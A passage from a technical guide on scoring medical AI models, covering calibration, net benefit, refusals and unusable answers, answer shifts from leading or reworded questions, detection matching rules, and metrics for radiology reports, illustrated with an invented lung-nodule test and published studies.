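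Finally, the tester can ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran 94 five-option quiz cases 20 times each. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement between runs separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, while the confidence stated on the first run had an AUROC of 0.53. The figures were 0.74 and 0.72 for GPT-5, and 0.67 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With so few cases, only the gap for Gemini is clear. Twenty runs cost twenty times as much as one and allow only 21 different scores. If the tester sets the model's randomness to zero, the runs will hardly differ, and varying the wording works better. Agreement across five prompts helped Sinhal and colleagues decide which patches to refer to a specialist,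 but MedGemma's stated confidence did not.

No method wins everywhere, so testers should try all that the model allows on development patients and fix one before the test.

### Calibration

A score can rank patients well and still be wrong as a probability. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual rate of a finding. Of 100 scans given a 20% chance of a nodule, about 20 should have one. AUROC cannot reveal a mismatch because it depends only on the order of the patients, which stays the same if every score is divided by ten.

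Testers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the cases into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of cases that have the condition, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose the invented model gives an 80% chance to each of its 140 flagged scans and a 1% chance to each of the other 860. Only 32% of the flagged patients have a nodule, a gap of 48 points. For the rest, the gap is 0.4 points. The expected calibration error is 0.14 × 0.48 + 0.86 × 0.004, or about 0.07, even though the probability given to flagged patients is two and a half times the actual rate. When a condition is rare, the many easy negatives dominate the average and hide the error that doctors would notice, so the tester should show the gap for each bin.

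Calibration matters most in the bins near the point where doctors change what they do. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* gives the example of deciding whether to add chemotherapy for a marginal benefit, where a poorly calibrated model can lead to the wrong action despite a good overall score. Calibration at one prevalence does not carry over to another. A 90% probability for flagged patients would be correct in the test set above, where half the patients are ill, but far too high at the hospital, where 32% of flagged patients have a nodule.

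Lotfinia and colleagues found calibration errors between 0.25 and 0.51 for the language models they tested. Even wrong answers had an average probability of 81% to 98%, so a radiologist who relied on those numbers would have had little warning of a mistake.

### Net benefit

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. An action threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor would act, for instance by recalling the patient. A threshold of 5% means that the doctor accepts 19 needless recalls to find one patient with a nodule. Net benefit uses that exchange rate to subtract the harm of false alarms from the good of correct ones:

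net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the action threshold. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* uses this formula for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, and compares the result with treating every patient and treating none. For the invented model at a 5% threshold, net benefit is 0.045 − 0.095 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.040. Recalling everyone scores 0.050 − 0.950 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0, and recalling nobody also scores 0. The model's net benefit is the same as finding 40 nodule patients per 1,000 scans with no false alarms.

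Other thresholds give a different picture:

| Policy (invented) | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 0.046 | 0.037 | −0.004 |
| Middle cut-off | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| High cut-off | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Recall everyone | 0.040 | 0 | −0.188 |

If recalls do so little harm that doctors would act on a 1% chance of a nodule, the model is at best slightly better than recalling everyone, and at the high cut-off it is worse. At 20%, the high cut-off is the best of the four options. The clinicians who will use the model should therefore set the action threshold before the test, along with the pass marks. Net benefit also counts every patient with a nodule equally, even though a 6 mm nodule and an obvious tumour are not equally important to find. It works best alongside AUROC and calibration, and *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for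 clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers state and justify their measures of all three kinds.

### Fast-answer models on 86 tasks

Some newer models avoid the problem of turning words into scores. A "System 1" model, named after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, takes a text or images with a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested four of them in October 2026 on 86 public tasks with 179,111 cases. They sorted the tasks into six groups and averaged the AUROC of the best model on each task:

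| Kind of task | Mean best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, such as exam questions | 0.94 |
| Understanding what a text states | 0.93 |
| Clinical judgement from text | 0.83 |
| Image perception, such as naming the body part | 0.89 |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | 0.84 |
| Findings on CT or MRI volumes | 0.69 |

A hospital that buys one model should expect somewhat less, because the best model differed from task to task. Results also varied widely around the averages. Among the CT tasks, AUROC was 0.90 for bleeding in the head but 0.54, barely better than chance, for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The models accept at most four images per request, so Yang and colleagues sent CT scans as single slices 3 to 10 mm apart. A small clot can lie between two slices, and so could the 7 mm nodule in the invented smoker's left lung. For screening, it also matters whether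 the model reads a report or the image itself. The best model had an AUROC of 1.00 for findings already stated in a chest X-ray report and 0.77 for findings on the X-rays themselves.

Calibration was also worse on images than on text, with a median expected calibration error of 0.11–0.17 compared with 0.05–0.07. When Yang and colleagues discarded the less confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 0.76–0.83 to 0.96–0.99 on text and from 0.66–0.70 to 0.79–0.91 on images. A hospital could hand the less confident half to staff, but up to about a fifth of the remaining answers on images would still be wrong.

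Triage nurses assigned the correct one of five urgency levels to 85% of emergency patients, while the best model did so for 56%. The nurses' figure comes from a study published in 2019, so the two were not tested side by side, and the models had only the written triage record. These differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The best AUROC on this task was 0.82, so a model can rank patients fairly well by urgency and still put nearly half of them in the wrong category.

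### Refusals and unusable answers

A language model sometimes declines to answer, hedges or runs out of space before it reaches a yes or no. Older screening software rarely does this, and the usual measures have no category for it. Dropping these cases can make the model look much better than it is. Suppose the invented model gave no usable answer for four of the five nodule patients it missed. Dropping those four raises sensitivity from 45/50 (90%) to 45/46 (98%), even though they have nodules that the model failed to report.

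In *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of reworded chest X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, mostly hedges such as "possibly", refusals and off-topic answers. Hedges are probably most common on difficult scans, so excluding them is likely to make the remaining set easier. Lotfinia and colleagues found that counting every non-answer as wrong lowered the accuracy of the text-only MedGemma from 55.3% to 49.8%, but that of Gemma-4-26B only from 68.8% to 67.3%.

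Yang and colleagues scored refusals as wrong and, for the AUROC, gave them a probability equal to the prevalence, which doesn't move a patient far up or down the ranking. That is a sensible default for a published comparison. For a hospital, it is better to score what would happen to the scan. A scan without an answer counts as a "yes" if it goes to the front of the radiologist's list, even when that makes it a false alarm, and as a "no" if it stays in the ordinary queue. Either way, the report should give the number of unusable answers separately for patients with and without the condition.

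Some failures come from the test software. Lotfinia and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-7B often reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. Quadrupling the limit raised the share of questions it answered from 93.9% to 99.8%. Under a terse prompt, another model wrote sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number", which a program that looked for the first "yes" or "no" recorded as "no". Sinhal and colleagues corrected about 2% of MedGemma's labels because their first program had recorded "no tissue or debris" as a finding of debris. Reading a few hundred raw answers by hand catches most of these errors.

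### Answers that follow the question

A doctor may ask "Is there a nodule?" or "This looks like a nodule, doesn't it?" The scan is the same, so the answer should be too. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, tested 14 models with questions in three forms. A positive question contains a cue towards the right answer, a neutral one contains no cue, and a negative one contains a misleading cue. In one negative example, the model must pick the coloured box that contains fluid around the heart, and the question adds that it "seems to be blue" when the correct box is yellow. These are some of the accuracy figures for detecting abnormalities:

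| Model | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-14B | 96.1% | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 88.4% | 44.2% | 27.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 90.7% | 56.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.2% | 32.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 55.1% | 51.0% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that models rely on the cue instead of the image, but the scores for this task could also come from a model that gives the same answer every time. In the published example, the positive and negative versions both ask whether there is a lesion in a marked area. If the right answer is "yes" in the positive version and "no" in the negative one, as the design implies, a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. Janus-Pro-7B's average over the two versions is close to that, at 52%. The neutral version asks which of four organs contains the lesion, so its scores aren't directly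 comparable.

A cleaner test keeps the patients and correct answers fixed and changes only the wording. For the invented model, the testers could ask about all 1,000 scans in three ways: plainly, with a remark that the referring doctor suspects a nodule, and with a remark that an earlier reader found nothing. They would then report sensitivity and specificity for each wording. A question that suggests a nodule probably acts like a lower cut-off, increasing both the nodules found and the false alarms, so the shift could be hidden if the testers reported only accuracy.

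Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change a model's answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan paired 26,850 chest X-ray questions with paraphrases, and between 3% and 37% of the answers flipped, depending on the model. Replacing a term with a synonym flipped 6% to 8% of answers, while changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" flipped 25% to 35%. But consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B, but it also kept 85% of its answers when a blank image replaced the X-ray.

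For this reason, Lotfinia and colleagues swapped each radiograph for one from another patient with the opposite answer. Four systems changed only 48% to 60% of the answers they had originally got right. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image. Always answering "yes" would earn a perfect score on the 452 questions where the finding was present, so a screening test needs healthy patients as well as ill ones. A model that passes these checks may still flag the right patient for the wrong spot on the scan, which only a detection test can show.

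### A language model screening 9,622 reports

Screening of text is already in use for research. Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026), in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, wanted to establish the usual size of the brain's fluid-filled chambers, the ventricles, at each age. For that they needed head CTs from patients without certain brain diseases. A keyword filter cut 42,211 reports to 9,622. A version of the open model Llama 3 tuned for German then answered yes/no questions about each report on the hospital's own computers. A doctor who could not see the model's answers checked 471 reports picked at random:

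| Finding in the report | Prevalence | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged ventricles | 12.1% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| White matter lesions beyond a mild grade | 14.6% | 97.9% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Stroke | 12.3% | 97.5% | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| Defects in the brain tissue | 18.0% | 96.6% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| Space-occupying lesions, such as tumours | 4.7% | 96.8% | 81.8% | 62.1% |

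Accuracy differs little between the five questions. For space-occupying lesions, always answering "no" would have been 95.3% accurate, and the model missed 4 of the 22 reports that mentioned one. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 61% to 93%. These misses matter more than the low positive predictive value, because a miss can put a patient with a tumour into the reference group, while a false alarm only discards a usable scan. At the rate in the check, the model would have missed about 80 such lesions across all 9,622 reports, although its other questions would have excluded some of those patients.

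The model then screened 210,761 clinical summaries for dementia and other brain disease. To check this step, a radiology resident read 50 summaries that the model had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, and Vishwanathan and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 96%. But half of the sampled summaries were flagged, compared with only 3% of all summaries. Choosing cases by the model's answer distorts sensitivity, just as choosing them by disease distorts predictive value. Two of the 25 sampled summaries that the model had cleared in its first pass should have been flagged. If the same 8% applies to all 192,829 summaries cleared in that pass, the model missed about 15,400 and its sensitivity was nearer 28%. A sample of 25 is too small for a precise estimate, but even a true rate of 2% would put sensitivity at only about 61%. The effect on the study was probably much smaller, because patients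 had about 40 summaries each and one flag was enough to exclude them. Weighting each group by its real size before calculating sensitivity would have revealed the problem.

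## Scoring the detection of individual findings

In the detection task, the invented model marks the location of each nodule it finds, and it makes 140 marks on the 1,000 scans. (It also flagged 140 scans in the screening task, by coincidence.) The testers match each mark to a nodule on the reference list, or record that it has no match, and then count the results.

Suppose 56 of the marks match one of the 80 reference nodules:

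- Recall is 56 / 80 = 70%.
- Precision is 56 / 140 = 40%.
- F1 is 2 × 56 / (140 + 80) = 0.51.
- The other 84 marks are false, which makes 84 / 1,000 = 0.084 false marks per scan, or about one in every 12 scans.

Now suppose the testers require a closer overlap, and only 40 marks still match. Recall falls to 50%, precision to 29% and F1 to 0.36, although the model has not changed. Each of the 16 marks that no longer match counts as two errors, a false mark and a missed nodule.

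### Matching marks on images

*Metrics reloaded* divides the matching step into a localisation criterion, for deciding whether a mark is close enough to a reference object, and an assignment strategy, for resolving cases where several marks could match the same object.

The usual localisation criterion is intersection over union (IoU), which drops more for small objects than for large ones when the position error is the same. Suppose the model draws a box of the right size around the smoker's 9 mm nodule, but 2 mm off in each of the three directions. The model's box and the reference box share 343 cubic millimetres of a combined 1,115, giving an IoU of 0.31, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.1 but a miss at 0.5. The same 2 mm error on a 30 mm tumour gives an IoU of 0.68, which is a hit at both thresholds. *ConfLUNet* (2025), a method for finding multiple sclerosis lesions, uses 0.1 because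 three-dimensional lesions vary so much in size and shape.

Testers can also measure the distance between the centres of the mark and the finding. *Tri-Reader* (2026), a lung nodule system, uses the rule from LUNA16, a public nodule-detection challenge. The centre of the mark must lie within half the nodule's diameter of the nodule's centre, or within 5 mm for nodules of 10 mm and above. The smoker's box is 3.5 mm off centre, within its 4.5 mm limit, so it counts as a detection.

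The threshold can have a modest or large effect on published scores. In *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, raising the IoU threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered sensitivity from 95% to 87% on 164 CT scans, in which most tumours were at least 5 cm across. *Longitudinal tracking of multiple sclerosis lesions in the spinal cord* (2026) reports a method that matches each lesion to the same lesion on a scan from another date. It matched 23 of 24 lesions at the loosest threshold and 10 at the strictest, so F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.59.

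The rule for counting a detection as correct should depend on the intended use. A mark near the centre of a finding is enough for a radiologist who only needs to know where to look, but a tool that measures growth needs a tight outline. *CARDEA* (2026), which covers narrowed heart arteries, reports F1 at an IoU of 0.5 and again under a relaxed rule that also accepts a box if at least 60% of it lies on the reference box. Reporting both scores shows how many errors are only in the size of the box.

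The strategy for assigning marks to nodules affects the score when the model marks one nodule twice or draws one large box over two nodules. Most protocols allow each nodule one mark, so a second mark on the same nodule counts as a false positive. *ConfLUNet* pairs a prediction with a lesion only if each is the other's best match, which prevents one large prediction from counting as a detection of several lesions.

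### Matching facts in text

Findings in a clinical note have no image coordinates, so testers compare stretches of text, called spans. Suppose a note contains "9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" and the model extracts "nodule in the right upper lobe". Under exact matching, this counts as both a false extraction and a miss. Under partial matching it is a hit, but so is "right upper lobe", which leaves out the nodule. Concept matching compares meanings, so "HP" and "hypersensitivity pneumonitis", a lung inflammation, count as the same answer, which suits a disease registry. Exact matching suits the removal of names from reports, since half a surname can still identify a patient.

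A text can also mention a condition that the patient does not have, as in "no pulmonary embolism", or no longer has, as in "pneumonia in 2019". The reference list therefore needs a status for each fact, such as present, absent, past or uncertain, and a match should require the right status as well as the right words.

Detection scores fall quickly as the criteria for a match get stricter. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) introduces CheXTR, which lists the findings on a chest X-ray before a report is written. Its F1 is 0.488 when only the name of the finding must match and 0.328 when its presence and exact anatomical region must match too. Some of that drop may come from the reference standard. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 extract the findings from the test reports twice, and the two lists agreed on name, presence and location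 for only 82% of findings. They reconciled the rest with a third pass, fixed rules and manual review.

### Counting by finding, by patient and by scan

Recall per finding gives a patient with twelve nodules twelve times the weight of a patient with one. The test set in *A Novel Deep Learning-Based (3D U-Net Model) Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection Tool* has 5,669 nodules in 401 scans, an average of 14 per scan, so a few patients with widespread disease could dominate the result. The paper therefore also gives a count per patient.

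In the invented test, 36 of the 50 patients with nodules (72%) have at least one correct mark. The model answered "yes" for 45 of the 50, so at least nine received a correct "yes" without a mark on any real nodule. A radiologist who checked only the marked places would miss the nodules in those patients. The count per patient is also lenient because it counts the smoker as a success, although the model missed the nodule in the left lung.

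Testers should also break recall down by size. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* reports that a model found 69% of 479 liver tumours at a very loose IoU threshold of 0.025. It found 98% of the tumours in the largest quarter and 30% of those in the smallest quarter. Small targets may also partly explain why the baseline model of Stegeman and colleagues scored zero on UNICORN's lung nodule detection task.

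False marks per scan measure the extra work for the reader, which precision does not. The lung nodule software in *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system* had a precision of 46% on scans with 5 mm slices, close to the invented model's 40%, but it made 2.8 false marks per scan, 33 times as many as the invented model. Its precision stayed up because its patients had about three nodules each. The number of false marks per scan also depends on which scans are used. *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT* reports 0.29 false marks per scan on 136 scans without any nodule, and the figure could differ on scans of sick patients.

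### Curves and missing confidence values

A detector that gives each mark a confidence value has an adjustable cut-off, like a screening model. Lowering the cut-off can find more nodules but also add false marks. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots sensitivity per finding against false marks per scan at every cut-off. *Tri-Reader* summarises the curve by averaging sensitivity at seven false-mark rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan.

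Average precision is another summary. The tester ranks all marks by confidence, accepts them one at a time, notes the precision each time a mark hits a new nodule, and divides the sum of these precisions by the number of nodules. Suppose there are four nodules and five marks, ranked hit, hit, false, hit, false. The precisions at the three hits are 1, 1 and 0.75, so average precision is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69. If the order is false, hit, false, hit, hit, average precision is 0.40. F1 for all five marks is 0.67 in both cases.

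A language model usually writes its boxes as text, with no confidence values, so its marks can't be ranked. The invented model therefore gives only one point, 70% sensitivity at 0.084 false marks per scan. That false-mark rate is below the lowest of the seven points on the FROC curve. Giving every box a confidence of 1 does not help. *WasteBench* (2026), a test of rubbish detection with the same problem, explains that average precision would then depend on the arbitrary order of the boxes.

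Recent work offers several ways around this:

- Report one operating point. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses F1 at an IoU of 0.5, and *LocAnyMed* (2026) averages F1 over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A conventional detector in the same comparison then needs a cut-off. *WasteBench* set it at 0.25 for all detectors, and one had very low recall because most of its scores were below that. Choosing each detector's cut-off on development cases would be fairer.
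- Take confidence away from everyone. *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) computes average precision with constant or random values for conventional detectors too. This removes the advantage of having confidence values, but a hospital may want that advantage.
- Invent a ranking. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) ranks boxes by area. On everyday photographs, average precision varied by only about 0.5 points between several such rules. That makes the score repeatable, but box size is not a measure of how sure the model is.
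- Extract real confidence from the model. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes a medical model that had learned to give only answers. Adding a request for confidence produced no usable value in 726 attempts, so its developers calculated probabilities from the model's next-token scores. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) looks for signs of error in the model's internal states.

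Only the last approach can produce a meaningful FROC curve, and only if the values separate good marks from bad ones. A model's stated confidence may not do this. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested eight models on finding lesions in brain MRI slices. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, but its mean stated confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Until a model has useful confidence values, an honest report gives its recall, precision and false marks per scan at its one operating point.

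### Averaging over many findings

When a test covers several findings, the micro-average adds up all the hits, false marks and misses before calculating one F1. The macro-average calculates F1 for each finding and takes the plain mean. Suppose the testers extend the invented test to three more findings:

| Finding (invented) | Present | Correct marks | False marks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | 300 | 270 | 30 | 0.90 |
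| Fluid around the lungs | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Nodules needing follow-up | 80 | 56 | 84 | 0.51 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the main artery) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model missed all five arterial tears, which can kill within hours. Finding them all would raise the micro-averaged F1 only from 0.81 to 0.82, but would raise the macro-average from 0.58 to 0.83. The macro-average is noisy when a finding is rare, though, because finding one of the five tears would add 0.08. It also gives emphysema and a torn artery equal weight. A dangerous finding therefore needs its own pass mark and enough cases to test it.

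Real systems can show gaps this wide between micro- and macro-averaged scores. CheXTR's F1 on finding names is 0.488 by micro-average and 0.200 by macro-average, and it found only 5% of the findings with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the training reports. Seibold and colleagues also scored a trivial baseline that does not use the image. It reached 0.256 by micro-average, about half of CheXTR's score, and 0.015 by macro-average.

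### Two studies of clinical notes

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, tested 46 models on 380 notes, 180 from the US National Institutes of Health and 200 from a Boston hospital. For each note they asked about 29 conditions one at a time, and another model turned the answers into yes or no. These are some of the micro-averaged results:

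| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 15.1% | 26.3% |

The right answer was "yes" for 1,666 of the 11,020 pairs of note and condition. A program that always answers "yes" would therefore have an F1 of 26.3%, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model did no better. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same F1, but GPT-4 missed about 650 conditions and wrongly reported about 200, while Llama missed about 360 and wrongly reported about 700. Because it missed fewer conditions, Llama is the better choice for a researcher who will check every "yes" by hand.

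The 46 models ranked almost identically by micro-average and macro-average, with a correlation of 0.97. Either average is adequate for choosing a model, but both hide the differences between conditions. The Llama family had an estimated F1 of 77% for high blood pressure, which 192 notes mentioned, and 12% for drug abuse, which nine mentioned. All the models are old by now, and newer ones might do better.

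Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about 100 notes from a clinic for interstitial lung diseases, which inflame or scar the lungs. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 0.96. Three specialists averaged 96.2% accuracy, which probably overstates their performance because the same three had agreed on the reference answers.

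The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested in both studies and had an F1 of 0.72 in the first and 0.93 in the second, so the gap is not due to a difference in models. Part of the gap comes from prevalence. The published scores imply that about a third of the right answers in the lung study were "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.50 there, compared with 0.26 in the first study. The questions also differed. Chen and colleagues refined theirs on ten other notes until GPT-4o made no mistakes. Their final question about lung scarring lists the diagnoses, scan findings and drugs that count as "yes", treats a ruled-out diagnosis as "no", and gives priority to the doctor's assessment when sections of the note conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues used one general form of question, which did not separate current conditions from past ones.

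Rules could not resolve contradictions within notes, so accuracy on whether symptoms had worsened was only 80% to 90%. Some notes described a worse cough in the history but a stable patient in the assessment. Matching also became harder when Chen and colleagues asked for one of seven diagnoses instead of a yes or no, because models answered with abbreviations or ranked lists. The testers counted the first item in a list unless the list included "unclassifiable". For gpt-oss-120b, the macro-averaged F1 was 0.923, and the average weighted by the number of patients was slightly lower, at 0.913. Perfect scores on rare diagnoses can produce this difference, and sarcoidosis, with a score of 1.00, had only four patients.

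### Scoring detection inside a report

In grounded reporting, a model ties each statement in its report to a box or outline on the image. When clinicians will read the report, testers should score detection on grounded reports, because a model may mark a nodule on request and still leave it out of the text. They should not substitute a test that names the finding in advance. For example, Xu and colleagues ask their model for the box around pneumonia on X-rays that show it, which measures localisation but cannot reveal false alarms.

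Xie and colleagues score grounded reports in two stages. An LLM judge decides whether each finding in the generated report matches one in the reference report, which requires the same disease, form and location and no contradictory detail. Each reference finding can match only once. For matched findings only, they then measure how much the outlines overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. HoloCT's mean Dice was 0.234, against 0.186 for the pipeline of two specialised models. The pipeline's segmentation model had trained on annotations that overlapped with the test set, so the comparison probably favours the pipeline.

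A score computed only on matched findings can be lower for the better detector. In a screening test where HoloCT named several kinds of lesion at once, it had a higher macro F1 than nnU-Net, a standard outlining program (0.776 against 0.647). Its Dice on the lesions it found was lower (0.360 against 0.519), which Xie and colleagues attribute to the harder cases that it found and nnU-Net missed. Counting every missed lesion as a Dice of zero would remove this distortion.

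*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) uses RadFact, which checks whether the reference report supports each sentence, and then whether the box is right. *CURE* (2026) merges all the boxes for a region or finding into one area before calculating IoU, which can hide a miss. If a model boxed the smoker's 9 mm nodule perfectly and missed the 7 mm one, the merged IoU would still be 0.68. *RadMatch* (2026) extends finding-by-finding matching to everything in a report, including statements that a disease is absent.

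Location scores need a trivial baseline too. Seibold and colleagues compared reports with boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays, and counted a finding as correctly placed if the model's region contained the centre of the radiologist's box. On one public set, MS-CXR, the report generator MAIRA-2 correctly placed 91% of the findings it named, while a program that knew the diagnosis and always pointed to the usual place for it scored 94%. On a second set, VinDr-CXR, that program scored only 65% and CheXTR scored 96%. But CheXTR named only 39% of the findings there, so it both named and correctly placed about 37% of them. Its regions are also whole anatomical areas, which easily contain the centre of a small box, and its accuracy fell to 13% when the score also took overlap with the radiologist's box into account.

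## Scoring written reports against a reference report

One of the 50 invented patients with a nodule also has fluid around the left lung. The radiologist's report is the reference, and the testers score two other reports against it:

- Reference: "8 mm nodule in the right lower lobe. Moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size."
- Wrong report: "Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size."
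- Reworded report: "0.8 cm lesion at the base of the right lung. Moderate fluid around the left lung. No collapsed lung. Heart not enlarged."

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by escaped air. The wrong report puts the fluid on the other side and leaves out the nodule. The reworded report is correct. These are the scores that the common measures would give, if the software behind them extracted every finding correctly:

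| Measure | Wrong report | Reworded report |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RadFact, precision and recall | 0.67 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 2 | 0 |

Higher is better in every row but the last.

### What each measure compares

BLEU-1 is the share of a report's words that also occur in the reference, multiplied by a penalty if the report is shorter than the reference. Fuller versions of BLEU also count runs of two to four words. All nine words of the wrong report occur in the reference, including "right", which the reference uses for the nodule, so its BLEU-1 score is just the length penalty, e^(1 − 17/9) = 0.41. The reworded report has no length penalty, but 6 of its 22 words occur in the reference, so it scores 0.27. ROUGE-L finds the longest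 series of words that appears in the same order in both reports, even if other words come between them, and calculates F1 from its length. That series has eight words for the wrong report, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (17 + 9) = 0.62. It has six words for the reworded report, so F1 is 2 × 6 / (17 + 22) = 0.31. Both measures therefore give the dangerous report a higher score than the reworded one.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report and averages the similarities. "Fluid" then gets partial credit for matching "effusion", which raises the reworded report's score. But "left" and "right" occur in almost the same contexts and have similar embeddings, so swapping them lowers the score only slightly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in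 *RadSEM* that two sentences can be similar in wording and topic even though they cannot both be true of the same patient.

CheXbert labels a report for 14 categories common on chest X-rays, such as pleural effusion and pneumonia. An F1 score then compares the labels of the two reports. The categories do not specify which side a finding is on, so the right-sided effusion counts as a match, and only the missing nodule lowers the score. A later labeller, SRR-BERT, has 55 categories, which is still few for a CT report.

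RadGraph F1 compares networks of terms extracted from the two reports. Software links "effusion" to its location, "pleural", and to its descriptions, "moderate" and "left". The score is the F1 for the terms and links that the two networks share. Getting the side wrong lowers the score about as much as getting "moderate" wrong. RadGraph F1 also penalises the reworded report, because "fluid" does not match "effusion".

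RadCliQ linearly combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert embedding similarity and RadGraph F1, using weights fitted to radiologists' error counts. The weights can favour the better components but can't add information that all four lack, and none of the four treats naming the wrong side of the body as a serious error.

The newer measures use a large language model to compare the findings. In GREEN, a model lists the clinically significant errors in six categories, such as missed findings and wrong locations. The score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. The wrong report has two correct statements and two errors, so it scores 2 / 4. RadFact splits both reports into single statements and checks whether the other report supports each one. The reference supports two of the three statements in the wrong report, so precision is 2 / 3. The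 wrong report supports two of the four statements in the reference, so recall is 2 / 4. A missed cancer and a missed old rib fracture would lower recall equally.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each abnormal finding by its importance. An urgent finding counts 1, one that changes treatment without being urgent counts 0.5, a minor one counts 0.25, and a change normal for the patient's age counts 0. The weight depends on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts 0 at age 75 and may count 0.5 at age 25. A matched finding with weight w and attribute errors with total weight e earns w × w / (w + e). The score is:

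CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

In the example, the nodule and the effusion each have a weight of 0.5, and reporting the wrong side counts as an error of 0.5. The credit is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25 for the effusion and 0 for the nodule, so the score is 0.25 / 1 = 0.25. If false findings outweigh the credit, another formula keeps the score above −1.

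CRIMSON gives a report that calls everything normal a score of 0 whenever the reference contains an abnormality that counts. A report that puts an effusion in the wrong place therefore ranks above one that calls everything normal. Baharoon and colleagues justify this ranking by arguing that a radiologist checks the draft, and even a misplaced effusion draws attention to the problem. That argument fails for a referring doctor who never opens the images. CRIMSON also leaves out normal statements, because radiologists differ in how many they write. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a blood clot and there is none, a report that never mentions clots does not get a lower score.

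### How to test a measure

Researchers test whether a measure agrees with radiologists by having radiologists count the errors in a set of reports and checking whether the measure ranks the reports in the same order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of reports on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties. A good measure gives higher scores to reports with fewer errors, so its tau against an error count should be negative, although many papers reverse the sign.

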